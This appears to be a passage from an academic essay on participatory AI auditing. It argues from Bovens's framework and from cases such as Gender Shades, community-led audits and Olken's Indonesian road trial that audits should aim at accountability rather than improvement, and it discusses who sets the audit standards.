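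The longer people spend vetting an application, the closer they are likely to be to its designers by the time it goes on sale. This could weaken one of the benefits claimed for early audits. In the University of Glasgow announcement, Patrizia Di Campli San Vito suggests that participatory auditing could be a selling point for an application "vetted by a diverse range of people right from the start". A project could avoid the problem by recording the early participants' standards and asking other affected people to check the finished system against them.

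A design process can also end with no system. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, use "non-development" for an organisation's decision not to build a proposed AI system, and "abandonment" for a decision to stop building or using one. They reviewed academic and other literature to find reasons for these decisions and sorted them into six categories, ranging from ethical concerns to a lack of resources. One category is stakeholder feedback, which can be feedback the organisation asked for or resistance from employees, users or activists.

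Participants who persuade an organisation not to build something have taken part in design, because they influenced what would exist. Rezk and colleagues' phrase "system improvement" does not fit this case, since there is no system to improve. An audit could also lead managers to drop a proposal, if auditors found that it failed a criterion the organisation considers essential. But that finding would be correct whether or not the managers dropped the proposal.

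### Requests for features and co-designed audit tools

An audit can include requests for features and still be an audit, because many requests imply a standard. The search-workshop participant who wanted a way to report harmful results evidently thought that users ought to be able to report them. An auditor can check whether they can, and the workshop's search engine would have failed. The request for a feature to narrow the search term is harder to turn into a standard, because it is unclear how badly a search engine would have to handle an ambiguous query to fail. Rezk and colleagues interpret both requests as demands for recourse, meaning ways to contest or correct what a system did. This interpretation fits the request for a reporting feature better than the request to narrow the search.

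An auditor can pass such requests on as recommendations. Participants begin to design when they choose between versions of the reporting form or sketch their own. Scriven would let evaluators carry out the changes themselves only as a last resort, as when a co-pilot who has diagnosed a fault has to fix it because the pilot is incapacitated. Otherwise, people might suspect that a client can buy an evaluator's advocacy along with the evaluation.

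An audit tool may itself be the product of a design exercise. O'Hara and colleagues developed a clickable diagram that guides people through an audit, with separate routes for predictive and generative AI and for different levels of access to the system. They refined it in workshops with intended users, including health-service users, parents and librarians. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) reports on the co-design of auditing tools with educators in Hawaiʻi. In both cases, design and audit remain distinct because the participants design a tool that people then use to audit a separate AI system.

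A tool's design can limit what auditors find. O'Hara and colleagues considered the word "harm" too subjective, so auditors who use their diagram identify "events" instead, which they can rate by likelihood, by magnitude and as positive or negative. Someone who thinks it wrong in principle for a machine to score children may struggle to enter that objection as an event with a likelihood. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* seeks auditing processes that support different communities' values and ways of knowing, and warns that participatory design can reinforce power inequalities when people apply it uncritically.

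### What "system improvement" leaves out

Scandinavian unions started participatory design, which Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, describe as a political project to redistribute power over the technology that governed people's work. They note that the UTOPIA project produced a legal agreement backed by the unions' authority, and argue that participation was meaningful because the union had power independent of the employer. In their account, design researchers in North America later turned it into a method. Some researchers still use the older sense. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) distinguishes participatory design from co-design partly because participants in participatory design usually have an equal say in a project's goals and outcomes.

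If Pandey and Saxena are right about the unions, employers were answering to organizations with their own power decades before anyone proposed participatory auditing. In that case, when Rezk and colleagues contrast auditing with participatory design, they credit auditing with an aim that participatory design had first.

Rezk and colleagues could reply that they were describing design as people now practise it. The evidence largely supports them, since most of the AI projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed consulted people without giving them power over decisions. But a practice's usual shortcomings are poor evidence of its purpose. Otherwise, we could conclude that audits exist to protect reputations because the company wanted users' reports to go only to itself.

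The distinction is easier to defend without the word "improvement". Participatory design, at its most ambitious, gives people power over what an organisation builds, while participatory auditing gives them the power to judge what it has built or plans to build. People can have either power without the other. For example, a strong union can block a system without showing that it fails any criterion, and auditors can prove that a system fails without being able to stop its use.

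Pandey and Saxena's evidence is a reason not to offer people an audit instead of the decision they asked for. They analysed 22 documents about three cases in the United States: a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, a police surveillance programme in Detroit and a surveillance ordinance in Oakland. They argue that public agencies record participation in formats they can process, such as attendance counts and coded feedback, which filter out refusals and demands not to deploy a system. They found that a fully documented participation process in Detroit changed nothing. They chose the cases for contrast, so the study cannot show how common this is.

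Audits can have the same problem, because auditors can only check a criterion that somebody has made precise. Residents who do not want the police to scan their faces gain little from a finding that the scanner's error rate is too high, since the police could respond by buying a more accurate scanner. The residents could instead make "no facial recognition" the criterion. Every facial scanner would then fail the audit, but the residents would still need someone with the power to stop the police from using one.

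## Why an audit should aim at accountability rather than improvement

Residents who want the police to stop scanning faces need somebody who can demand an explanation from the police, judge it and act on that judgement. An audit can be done without giving anyone that power, so whether it should aim at accountability depends on what the people affected by the system need from it.

### What accountability requires

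Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that people used "accountability" for almost anything good in public life, including transparency, efficiency and integrity. This made it hard to establish whether a particular official was accountable. Bovens defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an *actor*, such as a minister or agency, and a *forum*, such as a parliament, court or journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

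Suppose a hospital uses a risk score to decide who waits for surgery, and a health inspectorate notices that patients from remote villages wait longest. The inspectorate requires the hospital to explain, and the hospital sends its figures and argues that the score reflects medical need. The inspectorate then asks why the score counts earlier admissions, even though villagers live too far away to come in often. It judges the score unfair and can fine the hospital or report it to the minister.

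If the hospital had only published the figures on its website, it would have been transparent, but nobody in particular would have had to scrutinise them. If it had invited patients to discuss the next version of the score, they would have taken part in a decision, but the hospital would not have had to justify anything. Bovens counts neither as accountability. Consultation happens before a decision, whereas an actor gives an account of what it has already done.

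Scholars disagree about whether consequences are essential to accountability. Some think it is enough for the actor to explain itself and debate with the forum. Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as having to explain oneself on television, and someone other than the forum can impose them. Many ombudsmen and audit offices cannot enforce their recommendations, for example, but parliament can take up their reports and press the responsible minister. Lay auditors could also work without power of their own if they reported to somebody who had it.

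On their own, users are in a weak position to hold an organisation to account. Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums. Clients, interest groups and the general public are social forums, and organisations mostly answer to them voluntarily. Bovens leaves open how far such groups are full forums, because they often cannot pass judgement or impose sanctions, and because an organisation cannot report to "the public" as it would to a court.

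### The argument in four steps

The argument for aiming at accountability runs as follows:

1. Whoever runs a system owes an account to the people it affects.
2. These people can judge the account only by a standard that its giver did not choose.
3. Advice to the owner of a system leaves the owner to decide what counts as a problem.
4. So the people affected need a finding that stands whether or not the owner acts on it.

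For example, if users advise a search company to stop favouring one region, the product team may decide that regional balance does not matter. But a finding that its search results favour one region remains true whatever the team decides, and the users can take it to a regulator or a newspaper.

### Who can demand an account, and by what standard

The claim that operators owe an account to everyone they affect is too broad. A search engine affects the pharmacy that drops from first place to third in its results, and a bank's fraud detector affects the fraudsters it catches. An operator that answered to everyone it affects would face contradictory demands. Public bodies already have a version of this difficulty, which Bovens calls "the problem of many eyes", because the forums they answer to judge them by different criteria. A company might say that answering to its shareholders, its customers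 and the law is enough.

The reasons for wanting accountability help narrow down who has a claim to it. In a democracy, voters delegate power to a parliament, which delegates it to ministers, who delegate it to officials, and each answers to whoever delegated the power. A public hospital belongs to this chain, so its patients have a claim to an account of its software. Nobody delegated power to a private search company, but Bovens gives another reason for accountability, which is to prevent the abuse of concentrated power. Although Bovens had governments in mind, the same reason applies to companies whose decisions people cannot easily escape. A job applicant, who cannot choose the software an employer uses, therefore has a stronger claim than someone who can easily switch search engines. Even the applicant's claim is only a moral one until a law, a contract or public pressure turns it into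 an obligation.

An audit can hold an organisation to a standard it chose itself. If a restaurant promises to keep its fish at 2 °C but keeps it at 6 °C, an inspector could reasonably hold it to that promise. Problems arise when the organisation giving the account also controls how the standard is applied. In 2018, IBM tested its own software for classifying faces as male or female and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Outside researchers found 16.97%. They had counted whichever answer the software rated more likely, while IBM had counted only answers with at least 99% confidence. IBM's figure may have been honest, but it excluded the lower-confidence answers. It is therefore safer to require that someone other than the operator controls both the standard and how it is applied.

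The law may already meet this requirement. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind, because courts apply detailed standards from statutes and precedents. Legal standards also come with a forum, unlike the standards participants set. Where the law is clear, an audit that ignored it in favour of users' own standards would lose its best chance of having consequences.

However, the law on AI is often unclear. Two accounting firms, for example, took opposite views of what counts as an option for users under the same article of the Digital Services Act. The law also doesn't cover many things that matter to people, such as whether a search for "famous doctor" returns any living people. Somebody has to propose new standards before a legislature can adopt them, and the political scientist Olsen, quoted in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, counts "formulating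 and applying normative standards" as part of accountability. A court could not fine a company for failing a standard that users have only proposed, but a newspaper could report the failure and a city council could refuse to buy the product.

A regulator or a university could also set a standard that the operator does not control, so none of this shows that the standard has to come from users. The case for participation rests on the first step of the argument, that operators owe an account to the people they affect. If they do, those people have a claim to decide what the account should cover.

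### Advice, naming and fixes

Practitioners can find users' reports valuable without doing anything about them. In the study behind the reporting tool *WeAudit*, 45 students at an American university audited the image generator Stable Diffusion and wrote 164 reports. The researchers then showed reports to 10 practitioners who evaluate generative AI. All of them found the reports useful, and several imagined adding parts of the tool to their own work. But the study did not track whether any report led to a change in a product.

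The practitioners' reasons also support the claim that advice leaves the owner to decide what matters. Several thought other users' surprise at a report would help a team decide what to fix first, and one compared it to knowing in advance what would attract attention on Twitter. *WeAudit* attributes this to a wish to avoid bad publicity rather than concern for the people harmed. A harm that surprises nobody, perhaps because the people who suffer it are used to it, would then get low priority. The researchers accept that tools like theirs leave practitioners to choose whether to act, and suggest that users also need ways to organise independently. One of their models is Turkopticon, a site where online workers review the people who hire them.

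HireVue, a hiring-software company, had even more control over an audit it commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) report in *AI auditing* that HireVue defined the scope and that critics accused it of misrepresenting the results. Critics also called the audit too general to support any specific demand. HireVue later announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, but only after a privacy group had filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission. Unlike ORCAA, the group did not need HireVue's agreement about which questions to ask.

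People who favour improvement can reply that fixes help sooner than blame. If software keeps misclassifying a woman, she benefits as soon as a better version comes out, while a lawsuit may take years. Cooperation also gets auditors more access. Birhane and colleagues note that auditors without a contract struggle to get information, and that companies can ignore them, dispute their methods or retaliate. A company may show its training data to an auditor who promises to help, but limit one who threatens to publish to what any customer sees.

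The best-known test of publicly naming companies suggests that it can also bring quick fixes. In the *Gender Shades* audit, Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender-classification software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ on portraits of members of parliament, chosen to include similar numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin. The software made most of its mistakes on darker-skinned women. The audit, published in February 2018, named all three companies.

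In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test that August and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the first audit had not named. The table gives the gap between each product's error rates for the groups it classified worst and best.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
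| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and IBM did so in 66 days. Their overall error rates fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, so the companies did not achieve equality by making the software worse for everyone else. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors together helped, because once one company had responded, the others risked looking worse if they did not.

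The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks in the table. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have improved as fast as the others from a worse starting point. The first auditors also chose which companies to test for reasons such as market share, not at random. The named companies improved quickly after the audit, but the figures cannot establish how much of that improvement was due to the naming.

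*Gender Shades* also shows that auditors can give a company time to fix a problem without letting it decide whether the findings are published. The researchers sent their paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the companies' names removed, and told them that publication would follow. The companies had about seven weeks to respond. Security researchers who find a flaw in software similarly tell the maker first, allow time for a repair and then publish. The benefit of earlier fixes is therefore a reason to warn the owner early, but it does not justify giving the findings only to the owner.

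Improvement can be a purpose of accountability. Bovens describes a "learning perspective", in which officials who may face sanctions look for better ways to work, and others in similar positions learn from seeing them questioned in public. On this view, the two aims conflict only when the system's owner decides against a fix. When that happens, auditors who wanted only improvement have failed, while those who aimed at accountability still have a finding that the people affected can use.

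### When people do not want a better system

Auditors who aim to improve a system assume that it should exist. Even if gender classification software were equally accurate for everyone, it would still guess people's gender from their faces, which some people might not want at all.

A fix can also cause a new problem. After *Gender Shades*, IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr under licences that allowed reuse. The uploaders could not have known that their pictures would help to develop facial recognition. Making the software more accurate for darker-skinned women meant that other people lost some control over pictures of themselves.

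The companies eventually restricted their products in June 2020, after widespread protests for racial equality in the United States. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law regulated it. The audit had given campaigners evidence, but the protests probably influenced the companies' decisions more.

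Courts and governments can stop a system altogether instead of improving it, a step its owner's product team is unlikely to propose. Birhane and colleagues credit Foxglove, a British non-profit that brings legal challenges over technology, with helping to overturn the use of the algorithm that graded school-leavers' A levels. They also credit it with getting the Home Office to stop using an algorithm that sorted visa applications.

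An auditor who tests only for equal error rates does not ask whether the system should exist, but a forum that hears the results can. For example, a parliament that learns of unequal error rates can ask why the police need facial recognition at all.

### Findings that reach a forum

By Bovens's test, a correct and published finding amounts to accountability only if someone has to respond to it. Rezk and colleagues ran their own search engine, so the search-ranking workshops had no outside operator to respond.

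The researchers could have used the workshops as evidence about search engines people rely on every day. Birhane and colleagues accept a widely used open-source algorithm as a stand-in for a commercial product, and BM25, one of the two rankers in the workshops, is long established. But a company can reply that its product works differently. To get an answer from an operator, the participants would have had to apply their standards to that operator's search engine and send the results to someone who could question the operator.

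This objection shows that the people affected need a forum as well as a finding, but the two do not have to come at the same time. The *Gender Shades* researchers had no power over anyone, yet Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited their results in letters to three federal agencies about police use of facial recognition. If only the product team has seen a finding, no one outside can use it in this way.

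Birhane and colleagues examined 341 academic audit studies, as well as audits by journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies, and concluded that only a subset led to accountability. Among academic audits of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned some form of "bias" and only 14% mentioned "accountability". Most of the researchers behind these audits aimed to publish, and they rarely attached demands to their results.

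The clearest successes came from outside universities. Journalists' investigations contributed to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing advertisements. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against cuts that an algorithm had made to support for people with developmental disabilities. Britain's data-protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The regulator is unusual because it can investigate, judge and punish, while the journalists needed the Department of Justice to act on their findings.

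Birhane and colleagues rank journalism first for impact, but their comparison favours it. They searched widely for academic audits, including obscure ones, but for journalism they examined two of the most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup. A local newspaper's investigation that led nowhere would not appear. They also counted media coverage as an impact, though it can happen without any consequences for the company. Finally, they define an audit as an assessment that aims, at least implicitly, at accountability, so their review cannot show whether such audits achieve more than ones that aim at improvement.

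Birhane and colleagues' advice on making audits effective is more useful than the ranking. They found that audits tend to have more impact when they name a particular system and specify what should change and who should respond. Whether the audit happens before or after release seems to matter less. Raji co-wrote both this review and the study of the named companies, so the review is not fully independent support for naming. Birhane and colleagues also warn that a narrow target can hide a wider problem, as when a company fixes only the product in the report.

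An audit can also protect the company it examines. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) repeats a warning from Birhane and colleagues about "audit-washing", in which powerful organisations use audits to look accountable without being so. In its reading, Birhane and colleagues ask auditors to explain why they are assessing a system and what they hope to achieve, as well as how they did it. A company could invite users to audit the colour scheme of a benefits website, publish the favourable result and never mention the algorithm that decides who gets benefits. The result would be true but would help the company more than the claimants.

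Community-led audits try to plan for a forum from the start. *Community-led AI Audits* (Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, 2025) describes a method in which auditors from the Eticas Foundation work with affected communities and the organisations that represent them. Together they choose a system, work out what information they can legally obtain, design the study, collect and analyse data, and recommend changes. The paper advises auditors and communities to fit the scope of the audit to whatever action the community can take afterwards, such as a lawsuit, because audits tend to have more effect when such action follows.

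They describe three cases:

- In Catalonia, Eticas audited RisCanvi, a tool that estimates how likely prisoners are to reoffend. Iridia, a group that defends prisoners' rights, helped to find people to interview and won their trust. The auditors then combined the interviews with a statistical analysis of substitute data, because little official data was public.
- In Spain, people with Down's syndrome donated data for an audit of Azul, an insurer's system that scans a customer's face, estimates age, smoking status and body mass index, and prices life insurance accordingly. An organisation that had supported them for years recruited the volunteers.
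- An audit of ride-hailing apps, still in progress in January 2025, asked whether Roma neighbourhoods get higher prices or worse service. A Roma organisation supplied the locations of settlements that official records leave out.

The cases are good evidence that communities can supply information auditors would struggle to get alone, but much weaker evidence of accountability. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues describe the results as something communities can act on, but they name no decision by a prison authority, insurer, regulator or court that followed. The Eticas Foundation's summary of the method lists advocacy campaigns, policy recommendations and legal action as uses for the findings, but gives no outcomes either. Birhane and colleagues looked at Eticas's consulting work before this paper appeared and also judged the impact of that work unclear.

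The RisCanvi audit found that the people the tool affected most directly were the least aware that it existed, and prison staff said they did not feel able to contradict its risk estimates. This hinders accountability before any question of consequences arises, since a prisoner who has never heard of a score cannot ask anyone to justify it. In such a case, an audit can be useful simply by telling people that the score exists.

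### Government audits and village meetings in Indonesia

Evidence from AI audits cannot separate the effect of an audit from the effects of other events at the time. A randomised trial can, and *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports one on road building in 608 Indonesian villages. It compared professional audits with wider participation by those affected as ways of holding people to account.

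Each village was about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme, typically about $8,800. A local team bought the materials and hired the workers. It received the money in three instalments and had to explain its spending at an open village meeting before receiving the next one. Usually only 30 to 50 people came, mostly from the village elite, because Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting uninvited and the village head normally issued the invitations.

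Before construction began, Olken randomly selected areas where every village in the study was told that the government's audit agency would definitely audit its road. Villages elsewhere had about a 4% chance of an audit. The auditors would inspect the accounts and the road, then read out their findings at an open village meeting. Olken independently assigned about a third of the villages to receive 300 or 500 invitations to each of the spending meetings. Another third received the invitations and anonymous comment forms, and a member of the research team summarised the comments aloud at the meetings.

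To measure how much money had gone missing, engineers dug holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors established local prices and wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of the road with what the village said it had spent. Some material always gets lost during construction, so the team also built four short test roads to measure the normal loss. Across the study, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

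Knowing that an audit was certain reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, so much of this effect must have come from officials expecting to answer for the money. In most cases the auditors found only procedural faults, not proof of theft. The villages therefore got better value for money from their roads without advice on how to build them, as Bovens's learning perspective would predict.

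Wider participation did much less to reduce missing spending. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, the comment forms produced hundreds of comments in each village, and invited villagers were more likely to discuss corruption openly at the meetings. But the average reduction was small and statistically insignificant.

The villagers had a forum, since the meeting could hold back the next instalment, but they may have lacked evidence and a strong enough reason to look for it. The invitations substantially reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up most of the budget. Olken suggests that people had a personal interest in checking wages but could leave checking the gravel to someone else. Workers also know what they were paid, while measuring the gravel in a finished road takes digging. The comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools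 distributed them. When the village government was involved, local elites could steer the forms towards their supporters.

Olken's result is a warning for participatory audits that give people a meeting and a form but no access to the system. It is not evidence against letting people set the standard, because Olken did not test that. The programme had already set the standard, that reported spending should match real spending, and the villagers could only help check whether it was met.

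The professional audits also had limits. Almost 20% of spending was still missing in villages that were certain to be audited. Officials in these villages also gave more construction jobs to their relatives, possibly because stealing had become riskier. A villager who had lost a job to the village head's cousin might have wanted the auditors to check hiring as well.

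## What makes a standard user-defined

Participatory auditing is meant to let people like Olken's villagers set the standards as well as check whether they are met. But organisers also give participants laws, worksheets and lists of examples, so the standards attributed to participants may be only partly their own.

### Four degrees of authorship

The table sets out four degrees of authorship, using a lender's credit score as the example.

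| Degree | What participants do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Applying | Check the system against a list that someone else wrote | "The law says lenders must give reasons. Does this one?" |
| Choosing | Pick a standard from a menu | Select "equal approval rates" from eight definitions of fairness |
| Adapting | Reword, combine or weight standards they were given | Keep "equal approval rates", but require equal error rates too |
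| Originating | State a standard that nobody offered them | "Owning a telephone should not count" |

In the TikTok exercise, participants in the search workshops were applying a standard, an article written by the European Union. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), a study of credit rating, covers the other three degrees. The researchers first asked 18 people without AI training what fairness meant to them, then showed them eight fairness metrics, which are formulas for measuring how differently a system treats groups or similar individuals. Participants could use a metric as it stood, combine several or devise something new.

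Participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen used a single existing metric and eight combined several. Another six were new measures of the model's decisions, and 18 were rules about what information the model could use and how much weight to give that information. By this count, participants originated about half of the criteria.

A standard can be user-defined without being new. Three of the six new measures were the false negative rate, here the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model wrongly rejects. Experts have long used it, but it was not on the researchers' menu, and the participants arrived at it independently. Participants who chose from the menu also made some decisions of their own. One, for example, applied a ready-made metric to unskilled workers. The clearest evidence that participants set their own standards is that ten of the 18 rules barred information such as gender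 or telephone ownership from the model's training. The study's software had no way to express such a rule, so these participants went beyond the options it offered.

In the community-led audits that Galdon-Clavell and colleagues describe, community members can start to define the standard before the audit begins, when they report a problem such as unfair loan rejections. Someone who calls a rejection unfair already has a standard in mind, even if it is still vague.

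### "Queering the Audits"

Organisers can also give participants categories of harm instead of standards. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, did this in a 90-minute workshop at the EurIPS 2025 conference. They are organisers of Queer in AI, a community group, and their 16 participants were queer people attending the conference. The participants worked in fields such as computer vision and AI policy, so they knew about AI but had no training in auditing. Each group of four examined one scenario:

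- a mental health chatbot, trained on transcripts of therapy sessions, that serves queer youth
- a free chatbot that chooses advertisements according to what users disclose about their identity, relationships and mental health
- a moderation model that removes "sexually explicit" images from social media
- a company that pays workers poorly to label hateful content, so that moderation models can learn from it

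The groups classified harms with the "4Cs", a taxonomy Livingstone and Stoilova published in 2021 for children's online risks. *Content* is what a system produces or promotes, *conduct* is how people behave with it, *contact* is the connections it creates or breaks, and *contract* is the terms people are subject to. Pranav and colleagues chose the taxonomy partly because people can use it without knowing a model's internals. They also argued that the categories fit any group of users, that society has often denied both children and queer people autonomy and dignity, and that some queer people are children.

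Each group had 30 minutes to write down on a worksheet what harms could occur, at which of five stages in the system's life they could arise, where someone could have prevented them, and what the group would ask as auditors. The groups then compared their main findings.

The therapy group worried that the transcripts would pass on the profession's history of treating queerness as an illness. It also thought a chatbot built to please would agree with users when a therapist would challenge them. But it accepted that the benefits might outweigh the harms for someone who could not safely see a supportive therapist. The advertising group pointed out that a user who disclosed a gambling problem might get casino promotions. The moderation group asked who had defined "sexually explicit", and wanted people to be able to report wrongful removals and get a timely answer. The labelling group objected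 to a forced choice between "harmful" and "not harmful", because a worker unfamiliar with queer culture might mark a drag performance as harmful.

All four groups traced harms to how the problem was defined and how the data was collected. They also agreed that the people most exposed to harm were least able to challenge the terms they had to accept.

Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the shared worksheet may have produced this agreement. Every group answered the same questions about each stage, starting with "Who decided this problem needs solving?", and "contract" was one of the four categories they had to consider. The scenarios also supplied some of the answers. The moderation group was told that the model disproportionately targeted queer creators, and the labelling group was told that the work was low-paid and psychologically harmful. The researchers did not run a conventional audit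 for comparison, so they cannot show that one would have missed these harms.

The agreement between groups is therefore weak evidence, but the participants still wrote some standards of their own. A category such as "contract" does not specify how a system should behave, so the moderation group set its own standard when it asked for timely answers to reports of wrongful removal. The group could not judge whether any platform met this standard, because the scenario described a type of system rather than a real product. Someone else could now test a real platform against it.

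### A law and a list of suggestions

Rezk and colleagues give two accounts of where the standards in their search workshops came from. In explaining why the workshops count as auditing, they write that the participants' values "emerged from the DSA auditing activity", meaning the TikTok exercise. In their workshop protocol, they instead treat the sticky notes that participants wrote afterwards as the standards. Both accounts can be true if the exercise prompted the notes, but standards that participants took from a law would be less fully their own.

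The law cannot explain most of the notes, because Article 27(1) does not mention relevance, bias or accuracy, the three most common themes. At most, its wording about users' options explains the participants' wish for control, the fourth most common theme.

The instructions for writing the notes are a more likely influence, since they included all three as suggestions. Rezk and colleagues say participants "entered with" these expectations, but they cannot know this, because they asked only after the exercise and with a list of suggestions. The list may not have made much difference, since most people would probably mention relevance if asked what they wanted from a search engine. The demand for results "not driven by marketing" is more likely to have come from the participants themselves, since neither the article nor the list mentions marketing.

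People can learn what the law requires and still set their own standard, as long as they feel free to reject the law or go beyond it. A tenant who learns that landlords must repair the heating may go on to demand it, and the demand is still the tenant's own. Luo and colleagues told their participants which characteristics the law protects before asking what fairness meant to them. Of the 15 criteria that used a single existing metric, only two concerned a protected characteristic. The other 13 concerned things like an applicant's type of job, so these participants did not limit themselves to what the law protects.

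Priming is a bigger problem when facilitators present a disputed interpretation as settled law, as the search workshops' protocol did with Article 27(1). A participant who later asked for more control may have been repeating the facilitators' interpretation. Organisers could reduce the problem by asking an open question before teaching the law, asking it again afterwards, and keeping both sets of answers.

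### Who counts as a user

The label "user-defined" is misleading if it makes organisers think only of people who operate a system, because many of the people a system affects never use it.

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, by Kallina, Bohné and Singh, shows that practitioners rarely involve such people. The researchers surveyed 130 AI practitioners, mostly about a specific system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them.

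| Group | Practitioners who said the system affected the group | Practitioners who involved the group |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people who were not users | 32% | 11% |
| General public | 28% | 4% |

By comparison, more than half involved typical end-users, and 23% involved experts in the field where the system would be used. Practitioners were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. Their motives may explain why, since the most common was to understand stakeholders' needs (58%), which helps to sell a product, and only 11% wanted to give agency to the people affected. The researchers recruited most respondents through an online survey platform, so they may not be typical of the profession.

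Organisers sometimes use stand-ins instead of the users themselves. In *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) analysed 56 publications and found that projects widely used them. In one educational AI project, educators imagined themselves as children. The resulting standard is still the teacher's, even if the teacher guesses well what frustrates a nine-year-old.

Participants also choose to speak for others. *WeAudit* cites research showing that users often audit in solidarity with marginalised groups, and 13 of Luo and colleagues' 18 participants tried to imagine the biases that other people might face. Five reasoned from their own disadvantages, including an immigrant who had once been rejected for being an immigrant. Speaking for others is better than leaving them out, but an audit report should say when participants have done so, because the people concerned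 might have asked for something else.

### A lender's staff and its rejected applicants

End-users and decision subjects can want incompatible things from the same system. Suppose 100 people apply for loans, of whom 80 would repay and 20 would default. The loan officers, who chase missed payments, want no more than 5% of loans to default. Rejected applicants want the lender to refuse no more than 10% of those who would repay. The lender can set either a strict or a lenient cut-off for the system's score.

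| | Strict cut-off | Lenient cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, and repay | 57 | 72 |
| Approved, but default | 3 | 8 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 23 | 8 |
| Share of loans that default (officers' limit: 5%) | 5%, passes | 10%, fails |
| Share of good applicants refused (applicants' limit: 10%) | 29%, fails | 10%, passes |

When two groups' standards conflict, an auditor can report both findings, state whose standard each one applies, and leave the trade-off to someone with the authority to make it, without deciding which group is right. The result of a vote would depend on whom the organisers had recruited, and practitioners involve users far more often than they involve other affected people.

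The officers have other advantages. The lender loses money when loans default, so it has a reason to listen to the officers. It has records of every default, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. An auditor who relied on these records could easily test the officers' standard and leave out the applicants'.

### Participants nobody elected

One objection to user-defined standards is that participants represent only themselves. Corsi, Melis and colleagues (2025), in *From inclusion to illusion*, report doubts about how well participatory processes reflect the range of interests in society. They add that participants are less accountable than elected politicians. This is a problem for an audit meant to hold others accountable.

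How much it matters that only a few people set a standard depends on what the audit claims. If an audit finds that a platform never answers reports of wrongful removal, the number of people who set the standard doesn't affect whether that finding is true. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (Ganguly and Moats, 2024) comments on an OpenAI project that tried out ways for the public to influence AI, and questions the assumption that participants must be representative or reach a consensus.

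Representativeness matters when organisers claim to know what "the public" wants, or when a standard would bind people who did not help set it. The lender's cut-off affects who gets credit and probably what other borrowers pay for it, and a dozen volunteers have no authority to decide that. *Power to the People* (2022) is sympathetic to participation but accepts that democratic institutions and laws are a better way to decide some norms.

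In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI, arguing that broad participation duplicates existing governance, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates moral oversights of its own, and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt calls for it. Himmelreich instead proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

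Himmelreich also argues that the case for participation is weak. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) reconstruct this argument in *Beyond Participatory AI* before answering it. According to Himmelreich, participation needs a justification because it is slow and expensive and may lead to worse decisions. That justification could come from coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives or involvement in a cooperative system, but Himmelreich holds that AI adds none of these. A court was already coercive before it used a risk score, and any pervasive effects come from the society around the software.

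Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people are coerced because they cannot opt out of AI when medicine, finance and the courts all rely on it. They also argue that nobody can separate a system's effects from society's, since developers' choices, such as how to define "fair", shape how institutions treat people. They would rather give representative groups real power over decisions than have everyone take part.

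The reply about coercion is too general to justify every participatory audit. People who can't avoid AI altogether may still be free to change search engines. The reply works better for credit scores, if every lender uses them. The point about developers' choices is stronger, because in the lending example, moving the cut-off changed who got a loan while everything else in society stayed the same.

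Himmelreich criticizes participation in decisions, whereas auditors only judge a system, so some of the objections apply less strongly to audits. The cost can be modest. The search workshops paid their 21 participants £840 in total, though staff time would add to that. *The urban right to AI* (2026) recommends spending more on participation where the risks are higher, and comparing the cost with that of a harmful system. To address the worry that participation leads to worse decisions, it recommends that residents decide on objectives and acceptable risks while experts choose the technical settings. Himmelreich's proposal to make public agencies more democratic could also help participatory audits, because such an agency would be a good place to send their findings.

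### Low expectations

People who are used to poor treatment may set low standards, a problem philosophers call "adaptive preferences". One search participant excused the weaker ranker by saying, "I don't expect tech to 'know' exactly what I meant". In the credit study, one participant thought the acceptable level of unfairness could depend on what a bank found acceptable. The immigrant who had been rejected could understand a bank being slightly biased against riskier age groups. Twelve of the 18 participants had been approved for a loan before, so people whom lenders had always refused might have been less forgiving, or even more resigned.

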